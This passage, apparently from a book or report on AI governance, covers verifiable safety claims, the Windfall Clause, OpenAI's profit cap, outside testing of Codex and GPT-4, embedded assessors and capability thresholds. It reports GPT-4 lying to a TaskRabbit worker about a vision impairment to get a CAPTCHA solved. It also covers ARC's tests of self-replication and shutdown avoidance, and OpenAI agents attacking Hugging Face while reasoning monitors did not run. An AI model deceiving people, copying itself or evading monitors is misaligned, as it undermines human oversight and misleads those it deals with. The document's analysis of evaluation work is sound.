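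Neither company simply applied a capability threshold. Anthropic states in a footnote to the Mythos system card that its responsible scaling policy did not require the restriction. OpenAI had already released the shelved model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, even though it was the company's first model to cross the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited that model to businesses so they could fix their vulnerabilities. Choosing the first customers carefully is a reasonable precaution against hackers, but it protects much less against a model that misleads its users.

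## Could a developer's promises be made checkable or binding?

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, outsiders had to take its word for how it had tested the model. Two proposals from 2020 addressed this kind of problem. One was a set of tools for checking developers' claims about their work. The other was the Windfall Clause, a contract that would commit a developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Developers and others have adopted many of the tools, at least in part, but no developer is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause.

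### What makes a claim verifiable?

The first proposal, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and made ten recommendations. Its 59 authors included people from OpenAI, Google and Intel. They thought AI principles were a poor basis for trust because outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was following them. They pointed out that aircraft passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technology that keep flying safe, not on the manufacturer's publicity.

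Brundage and colleagues called a claim verifiable if it could turn out to be false and people could find evidence about how likely it is to be true. This standard is looser than mathematical proof, but "we tested this model before release" barely meets it, because almost any test would make the statement true.

Suppose the hypothetical company Halden states more specifically that six outside biologists put 400 questions to its model between 1 March and 12 April, that the model gave dangerous help on eight of them, and that it released the same model on 20 April. Halden could be lying or mistaken about the dates, the testers, the score or the version, and checking each one requires different evidence.

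Rivals would want that evidence too. In the earlier payoff example, a company can have more reason to be careful if it expects its competitor to be careful. Checking the competitor's claims supports that expectation better than trusting them does.

### What could each group of tools prove?

Brundage and colleagues sorted their tools into institutions, software and hardware. The most important institution was the outside audit. An auditor could read Halden's private records, interview the biologists and confirm the score without publishing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker. But auditors need a strong reason to be truthful, and if Halden pays them, they may worry about losing a client.

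Red teaming would show that skilled people had tried to make the model misbehave, but not that everyone else would fail. Halden could also pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. If someone got weapons advice from the model within a week, the original score would look much less reassuring. An unclaimed bounty might only mean that few people had tried.

Sharing incident reports would reveal what the tests had missed. Other developers can learn from a failure that a company reports, but only that company is embarrassed by it. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggested that a neutral body collect reports in confidence and remove the companies' names.

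One software tool is an audit trail, a log of what people and systems did. It could show which version the biologists tested, and when. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face illustrates why such logs need protection. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May 2026. When the agents crashed the service that hosted the board, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. OpenAI had previously stressed the importance of monitoring its internal systems, but it later acknowledged that its monitors for the models' written reasoning hadn't run on the evaluations involved.

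Interpretability research studies how a model produces its answers. It might show whether Halden's model refused dangerous questions because of its safety training or because it recognised a test. Brundage and colleagues warned that a clear but wrong explanation could make people trust a model they shouldn't.

Privacy-preserving methods could protect both sides during a test. With encrypted computation, the biologists could question the model without being able to copy its weights, and Halden couldn't read their questions or train the model on them. This takes more computing power and requires the two sides to exchange more data.

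Another such method, differential privacy, adds random noise to data about individuals. Suppose Halden surveys users on whether they have ever asked for help with a dangerous pathogen. Each user flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the user flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If the true figure is 10%, about 30% will answer "yes": 5% truthfully and 25% by chance. Halden can subtract the 25 points and double the remainder to recover the 10%, but it can't tell whether any particular "yes" is true.

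Hardware could be used to check whether Halden released the model it had tested. In remote attestation, a computer uses a secret key to sign a record of the software it is running. A customer could compare that record with the version in the auditor's report. Secure enclaves, isolated parts of a computer, can protect a program even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. In one early experiment, training an image classifier inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 12.3 outside it, and the classifier's accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. But in 2020 enclaves were available only on general-purpose hardware, not on specialised AI chips, and researchers had found ways to break some of them.

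Measuring computing power could reveal work that Halden hadn't mentioned. If its chips ran for ten million hours that spring and its records accounted for only seven million, an auditor could ask whether the other three million went into a model that nobody tested. Brundage and colleagues also wanted governments to buy more computing power for universities, so that academics could check companies' results themselves.

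With all of this in place, outsiders would know that Halden had done what it said, but they would still have to judge whether 400 questions were enough and whether eight failures were too many. Halden would also choose which claims to make. Brundage and colleagues accepted that checking claims wasn't enough, and that governments and standards bodies would have to give developers better incentives.

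### What became of the ten recommendations?

By late 2026, developers and others had largely carried out four of the recommendations and made some progress on the other six.

| Recommendation | Carried out? | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Create a task force on conducting and funding outside audits | Partly | Brundage has founded an institute that promotes audits, but who should pay remains unsettled |
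| Run red teaming exercises and share methods | Largely | Leading developers do this routinely, though they share only some of their methods |
| Pilot bounties for bias and safety flaws | Largely | Twitter ran one for bias in 2021; OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid people to get past safeguards |
| Share more about incidents | Partly | A public database collects reports, but companies still decide much of what to disclose |
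| Develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses | Partly | The EU's AI Act includes logging rules for high-risk systems |
| Support interpretability research | Largely | Leading developers fund it, and Anthropic has used it to assess models before release |
| Develop and use shared privacy-preserving tools | Partly | Free tools exist, but developers rarely train their leading models with them |
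| Build security features into AI chips | Largely | Nvidia's leading AI chips have offered protected computing since the H100 |
| Measure one project's computing power in great detail | Partly | Some developers publish chip hours, but the largest companies disclose little |
| Fund much more computing power for academics | Partly | The United States and Britain have started programmes, which are small beside companies' spending |

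A developer can run a red team or fund interpretability research without giving anyone else power over its decisions, and a chip company can sell security features to banks and hospitals. Audits and full incident reports are harder to get because they can embarrass the company that has to agree to them. Not everything in the table resulted from the 2020 recommendations, because some companies already had red teams and many researchers wanted to understand neural networks for other reasons.

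### How would the Windfall Clause work?

A developer isn't obliged to keep its promises just because evidence can show when it has broken them. Brundage and colleagues also discussed legal commitments that would change a company's incentives, such as the Windfall Clause.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worried that advanced AI might put many people out of work while making a few companies extraordinarily rich. They proposed that companies sign a contract to donate part of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity, and that they sign it while such profits were still unlikely. The amount owed would depend on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The dollar figures here assume a world output of $120 trillion.

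| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket | Total owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | About $2.2 trillion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | No fixed limit |

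In 2026 Nvidia reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion. Four such quarters would make $261.2 billion, or about 0.22% of world output. Nvidia would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $141.2 billion, or about $1.4 billion. The true figure would be a little higher, because $65.3 billion is Nvidia's profit after tax. A company earning $2.4 trillion would owe $10.8 billion plus 20% of $1.2 trillion, or about $251 billion, which is just over a tenth of its profit.

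When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits reached the second bracket, while Apple earned about 0.06% of world output. Nvidia's profits are now well into that bracket. This also suggests a gap in the plan, because even if every AI developer signed, much of the money from AI might go to a chip maker that hadn't.

### Could directors legally sign it?

A company's directors have to act in its interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away its profits. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows charitable gifts if they are reasonable. Its courts take guidance on what is reasonable from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. Payments under the Windfall Clause could exceed that.

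O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should consider the promise's expected cost when the directors made it. They compared the promise to stock options. Facebook was valued at $100 million in 2005, and later that year it gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were probably reasonable at the time, even though they look very generous in hindsight.

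O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. This was only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

The argument gets weaker as a windfall gets closer. If the chance were 20% and the payments began in ten years, the same calculation would give about $340 billion. Directors would find that much harder to defend as reasonable and would be much less willing to sign.

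A company that signed early could benefit long before it had to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the clause would win over customers, attract researchers who wanted to work for a responsible employer, and make governments less likely to seize or heavily tax the company. They found a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where a mining company that had made a fortune from uranium offered the colonial government money for social welfare in 1946, partly because it feared nationalisation. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

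### Would it slow a race?

If a company expects to share in a rival's success, it has less reason to take risks to beat that rival. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race represents this weaker incentive as lower enmity. With a capability gap of 0.3, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.75 and halve the chance of disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to a model of AI competition. In the model, companies often gained by joining, joined more often when competition was more dangerous, and rarely wanted to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. These results are encouraging but depend on companies believing that the others will pay.

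*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues instead that the clause would mainly benefit companies' managers and could therefore intensify the race. The danger is greatest if managers can direct the donated money, because winning would then give them more personal power than if the profits went to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested giving companies some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign. Giving an independent body full control of the money would reduce the danger but make the clause less attractive to executives.

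### Would a rich company pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to try to avoid paying. To stop a company from moving profits to a subsidiary, they proposed that the contract cover the whole corporate group. Paying the money to shareholders first would be illegal, because the company must set aside what it owes before paying dividends. If the company sold its technology to another firm, the price would count as profit and the clause would apply to it.

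Moving to another country wouldn't cancel the contract either, but it might put the company's assets beyond the reach of the courts that could enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues recommended choosing courts with wide reach and a good record of enforcing their decisions. They acknowledged that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten officials. One of their suggestions was to give the body receiving the money access to any AI that would help the company in court.

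A company might also break the contract because doing so would cost less than honoring it. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, examines what would happen under English law if a company broke the contract just before its profits arrived. A judge would have to decide how much the lost donations were worth, and might dismiss a windfall as "remote speculation". Suppose the company expects to owe $250 billion, but a court has a 30% chance of awarding the full amount and will otherwise award nothing. Breaking the contract would then have an expected cost of $75 billion plus legal fees.

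The company could also sell its technology to a buyer who had acted in good faith, and English courts wouldn't force the company to break that second contract. The sale price might count as profit, as O'Keefe and colleagues argued, but an early sale could bring in too little to trigger a large payment. The law student suggested letting a panel of AI experts decide the damages. The student also suggested having the company promise shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something unique. Neither solution is certain to work, since a company would probably insist on sceptics on the panel, for instance.

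These problems may matter less than the clause's lack of signatures. Jason, who tries to revive the idea in *The Intelligence Dividend*, writes that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf". O'Keefe and colleagues never presented their schedule as ready to sign, and admitted they weren't very confident that companies should adopt the clause at all.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made the closest real commitment to a Windfall Clause in 2019, before the full report on the clause appeared. When it set up its for-profit arm, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised any excess to the nonprofit. In an example from TechCrunch, a $10 million investment would reach the cap at $1 billion. If it earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman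 as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now".

OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring. In May, Altman had argued that a more conventional company could more easily raise money and buy other businesses, Fortune (2025) reported. Investors had a good deal of leverage. SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

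The nonprofit received shares instead, which Not For Private Gain valued at nearly $200 billion in September 2026. To see what the nonprofit gained and lost, suppose the caps would have let investors and employees keep the first $500 billion OpenAI paid out, and the nonprofit now owns a quarter of the shares.

| Total OpenAI pays out over time | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part as a shareholder |
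|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | $75 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

With these invented figures, the nonprofit does better as a shareholder if OpenAI is only fairly successful, and much worse if it earns the kind of fortune that the cap was meant for. (The table leaves out the extra shares that the nonprofit may receive later.)

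Unlike most AI principles, OpenAI's cap on investor returns was part of a legal agreement. But OpenAI and its investors both wanted to remove it, and the public had no say. The nonprofit could have objected, but its directors also ran the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won other concessions but allowed OpenAI to remove the cap. Under a Windfall Clause, the company would sign its contract with the body that distributes the donated profits. If that body were independent, it could refuse to change the terms.

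### Revivals in 2025 and 2026

Politicians have since taken up the idea of sharing AI profits, though they mostly want the government to hold the shares. Prospect reports that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares, and Donald Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss a public stake. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* points out that either plan could leave other countries out and skew the government's incentives. For example, a government that owns shares in AI companies may be less willing to regulate them strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a global contract partly because national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them.

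OpenAI itself suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, according to the newsletter *Wind of change*, and it later proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI hadn't ruled out using the nonprofit's shares for its contribution. If OpenAI used those shares, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity would be paying on behalf of OpenAI's investors.

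Promises about safety have become more binding than promises about profit. Under California's Senate Bill 53, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself and made it weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. The older framework commits the company to working with outsiders on evaluations and tests of its safeguards, but under the new one it "may" seek their input. OpenAI could therefore release a model that no outsider had tested without breaking that part of the enforceable framework.

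## How did outside testing of GPT-4 begin?

In 2022, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test whether early versions of GPT-4 could gather resources and copy themselves without human help, although no law or published framework required OpenAI to allow outside testing. ARC did not test the version OpenAI released. Developers had already tried parts of the method on their own, in OpenAI's study of Codex's hazards and Anthropic's study of attacks on chatbots.

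### Rating the hazards of Codex

OpenAI introduced Codex, its model for writing code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The paper included a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and estimate how likely and how harmful each failure would be. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained how OpenAI had done the analysis.

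Engineers usually know roughly what a machine can do before they list its hazards. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex could write short, well-defined functions, but it struggled to keep track of four or more related variables and could not design a whole system. The team then rated each hazard for severity and probability, and looked up the combination in a table.

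| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic** | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| **Critical** | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| **Major** | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept after review |
| **Minor** | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

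One example of a hazard was that hostile groups might use Codex to build weapons systems. The team rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex couldn't handle anything so complex. A better model could change that rating, so the team wanted OpenAI to keep testing.

The team first rated two other sample hazards, biased code and insecure code, as critical and probable, which put them in a "stop" cell. It judged that controls such as usage policies and security tools would lower their probability to occasional, which left the decision to senior managers. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that they often had no numerical data for these ratings. A small change of opinion about probability could therefore change the result from stopping to letting senior managers decide.

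OpenAI also tested whether Codex would help criminals, and concluded that it didn't materially lower the barrier to writing malicious software. This was an early dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it normally would. A model's normal behavior may not show everything it can do. When a programmer's existing code contained subtle bugs, for example, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and the gap was wider for larger models.

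### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

In the Anthropic study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States to try to get a chatbot to say harmful things. Most came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They held open-ended conversations with the chatbot and, at every turn, picked the more harmful of two possible replies. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

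The researchers compared four kinds of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model;
- a model that had seen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a model that wrote 16 replies, of which a second model picked the two least harmful;
- a model that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Over 38,961 attacks, only the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got bigger. The models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack at any size, but they tended to be evasive. The models that had seen good examples were not significantly harder for live attackers to attack than the plain ones, a weakness that Anthropic missed in earlier tests with fixed questions, which had suggested that the examples made the models safer.

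About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results depend heavily on a small group. Ganguli and colleagues also didn't know what expertise their attackers had. Almost anyone can recognise an insult, but it takes a chemist to tell whether a model's instructions for making a poison would work.

### The experts who tested GPT-4

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, in fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, alignment, economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI admitted that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

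OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch. The experts used early versions of the model, including some with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, and had tested similar versions earlier.

Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It was better at writing convincing phishing emails, provided the attacker supplied background on the target. In chemistry, one tester connected the model to tools for searching papers, looking up molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. The system then found compounds for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had insisted on a university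 or laboratory address. The drug was chosen as a harmless example, but the same steps could find alternatives to a dangerous chemical.

OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the effect, but OpenAI did not wait that long.

### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

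Unlike the others, ARC's question didn't involve a malicious user. A model that could earn money, rent computers and copy itself might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, warned that criminals or hostile states could use such a system as a computer worm. The system might grow to millions of copies, and it might be impractical to stop if even a few people helped it.

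A language model only produces text, so ARC wrote a simple program that turned GPT-4's text into actions. The program let the model run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then asked whether this system could earn money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down if it ran on a rented cloud computer with a little starting money and an account for using a language model.

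ARC also tried smaller tasks that would help with this:

- carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person;
- installing an open-source language model on a new server;
- making sensible plans that recognised the system's own weak points;
- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- hiring people online to do simple jobs.

OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It gave no success rates for individual tasks and no passing score, so readers can't tell how close the model came to passing.

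### The worker and the CAPTCHA

One of these tasks, which involved a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs), became famous. In OpenAI's short account, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve the puzzle. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the answer. Boing Boing (2023) wrote that an AI with money to spend on TaskRabbit could apparently do anything.

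ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much people had helped the model. The researchers' instructions told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and should hire someone to open an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no web browser, so a researcher described each page to it in text and clicked and typed for it. The researcher was forgiving when the model's commands were unclear.

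The worker opened the account without difficulty, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to give the puzzle to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher replaced this plan with a written hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model went back to the worker. The worker asked the question about robots when the model requested help with this second puzzle. By the time the model had left the worker a tip and a five-star review and returned to the login page, the puzzle had expired. The researcher ended the test there, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

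ARC helped the model deliberately, to explore abilities slightly beyond what the model could manage alone. But OpenAI left both the hint and the failed login out of its system card, which made it easy to misreport that the model had succeeded on its own.

No researcher suggested the lie to GPT-4. The model produced it after reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, though the false name meant it was already posing as a person. The case is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie when a task called for one, but it does little to show that the model could act without help.

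### Why failure didn't prove inability

OpenAI listed several limits on the result. ARC had tested only early versions of the model. The released version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, both of which might help it replicate. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and didn't say how long they took.

Small improvements can matter a great deal in a long task. Suppose copying itself takes a model ten steps, and it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all ten is

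$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11%. If testers try the whole task five times, the chance that they never see it succeed is $(1 - 0.107)^5 \approx 0.57$. They would probably report that the model had failed, even though it could do the task about once in nine attempts. Now suppose fine-tuning or better tools raise the success rate on each step to 95%. The chance of completing the task jumps to $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

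A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because other testers might succeed with more time or better tools. Even an occasional success may be enough to cause harm, because a system that copies itself once can use the copy to try again.

ARC Evals reached a similar conclusion in its first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which it described as a pilot study for the tests that safe development would need. The researchers built four simple agents from language models and gave them 12 tasks related to replication. This time they didn't help agents that got stuck, and stepped in only to get around a model's refusals. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

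Even so, Kinniment and colleagues did not think their tests could rule out replication by agents in the near future. They thought fine-tuning could make existing models much more competent, even if the fine-tuning wasn't aimed at replication. For the next generation of models, with perhaps 100 times as much effective computing power, they wanted developers to test during training as well as afterwards.

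### What was new about the test?

Outsiders had tested OpenAI's models before GPT-4, including 23 researchers who looked for harmful uses of DALL·E 2. ARC was probably the first outside body publicly known to have tested a leading language model for a potentially catastrophic ability before the model's release. Its testing had limited independence because OpenAI decided which versions ARC could use and published the first account of the results.

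It is also unclear what a worse result would have changed. OpenAI had not published a rule on which findings would stop GPT-4's release, although its Codex team had drawn up a table with "stop" in six cells. The Deployment Safety Board's thresholds were secret, and Microsoft had run its test in India without the board's approval.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4's risky abilities. The model was already on sale when OpenAI published this. A model that tries to give a CAPTCHA to a copy of itself is probably a long way from surviving on the internet, but nobody had measured how far, or how much closer fine-tuning would bring it.

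### From ARC to embedded assessors

Outside testing became common in the years after ARC Evals proposed responsible scaling policies and became METR, but it remained narrow. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outsiders had mostly tested models before release and through external interfaces.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, which exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the problem. A model may be dangerous while only the company's staff use it, and the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic made a similar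 pledge.

On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and passages from OpenAI quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Tester | Main question | Access | A restriction |
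|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, before March 2023 | Can GPT-4 gather resources and copy itself? | Several early versions | No fine-tuning and no final version |
| METR, 2026 | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's own tests miss? | Versions from different stages of training, with training, test and monitoring records | The first phase covers one training run, OpenAI's largest with reinforcement learning |
| Apollo Research, 2026 | Do models try to undermine human control, and would anyone notice? | Released and unreleased models, training data, test results and some staff | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
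| Transluce, 2026 | How well do OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception? | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning and records of earlier tests | It can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, 2026 | What is happening inside a model during training? | The model's internal workings | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

ARC had asked what a model could do, while the assessors of 2026 mostly want to know what models try to do and whether OpenAI would notice. They can't learn that by sending questions to a finished model. They also have more time than some earlier testers, with six people from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months and Transluce's staff for six weeks.

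This is much deeper access than ARC had, but it falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought talking to staff was important because it reveals what an outsider has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

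OpenAI still decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for confidential information to be removed from reports. But Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee.

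## How did capability thresholds enter safety policy?

When ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, OpenAI had not named a result that would stop the release. Six months after GPT-4's launch, Anthropic published a policy with a numerical threshold. If a model succeeded at half of a set of tasks that required it to act on its own, Anthropic would have to pause training until it had stronger security. Similar rules had appeared in laboratory safety and in earlier writing about AI, but the writing about AI had rarely specified a measurable threshold.

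### Laboratories and tripwires

American biologists have worked with four biosafety levels since the 1980s, when the US government published a manual for microbiology laboratories. At level 1, researchers handle microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, often on an open bench. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or full-body suits. The level depends mainly on how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. Scientists can usually find out these things because the microbe already exists. The laboratory assesses the risk, often with a safety committee. It shouldn't do the work if it lacks the right equipment.

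The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar rule for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A "tripwire" would run diagnostic tests on a system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if there were signs of dangerous activity. Bostrom did not say what level counted as dangerous, so whoever built the tripwire would have to choose one. The developers would also have to decide what to do after a shutdown, which would achieve little if they made a small change and started the system again.

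### Karnofsky's imaginary company

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, considered what a developer should do if it were about to build AI that could transform the world. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes an imaginary company called Magma that could build such AI within a year and is at least six months ahead of everyone else.

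One of Magma's tests works much like a tripwire. The company puts an AI system in a virtual environment that the system could take over, and commits to spending $10 million on running it and then shutting down the environment and the system, whatever happens. The system has little to gain by behaving well, so one that wants control will probably take it, which would warn Magma. Karnofsky didn't want Magma simply to train the behaviour away, because that might only teach the system to hide it.

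Karnofsky's trigger was "a major threat of misalignment", meaning that the AI might pursue aims its developers hadn't intended. Magma's own staff would judge whether there was such a threat, partly by estimating the odds of a catastrophe. If they found one, Magma would use its evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. Karnofsky didn't specify how high the odds had to be.

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* imagines an international agency that could censure or shut down dangerous projects. The analysis assumes that the agency would rely on its expertise and reputation rather than a formal scheme in which "verifiable event X" led to "pre-specified action Y". This makes sense when nobody knows what the danger will look like, but a company couldn't tell in advance what would get it shut down.

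By December 2022, Karnofsky's proposals were closer to the later policies. In *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), he hoped that people would develop tests for dangerous AI, and that leading companies would commit not to build or deploy systems that failed them. Governments could later turn these commitments into regulations and treaties. The tests didn't exist yet, so this trigger wasn't measurable either. Karnofsky's example of such a commitment was Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. He thought people inside a company would find it hard to go against a promise like that, but Google deleted its promise in 2025.

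### "At some point"

In February 2023 OpenAI published Sam Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman thought it was important for developers to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. He added that developers might "at some point" also need "independent review before starting to train future systems", and that the leading ones might have to agree to slow growth in the computing power they used. He also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

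Review before training would be a big step because it could prevent a dangerous model from being built. But Altman didn't say when it would become necessary, name a reviewer or promise to obey one. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps drilling but plans to act responsibly later, and warned that even an honest company might keep waiting for a final proof of danger that never comes. One way to guard against this is to specify in advance what would count as proof.

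### The six-month pause

A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted Altman's sentence about independent review and added, "We agree. That point is now." The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute now counts more than 31,000.

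The pause was meant to cover models "more powerful" than GPT-4. Although GPT-4 was a real model, this threshold was still hard to apply because "more powerful" could refer to computing power, test scores or usefulness. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so a rival couldn't be sure whether its own model was bigger. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but didn't appoint anyone to verify it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree quickly.

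The signatories might have avoided some of this by setting a limit on computing power. *Safety standards*, an essay on AI regulation, proposes such "proxy triggers" because testing for the dangerous ability itself can take too many resources. For example, a whole industry might try to get a new model to do useful work in biology, and no single laboratory could match that effort before release. The disadvantage is that the same amount of computing power can produce a more capable model as training methods improve.

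During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter left unclear whether training could resume after six months if the rules weren't ready. No leading developer agreed to pause, and Musk, the best-known signatory, had founded his own AI company that month. The letter's main addition was the demand that all developers stop at once, which would have removed the disadvantage of stopping alone.

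### From test results to decisions

In May 2023, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and elsewhere published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which described what developers should test for and how the results should affect their plans. The paper focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, manipulation, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and spreading without human help.

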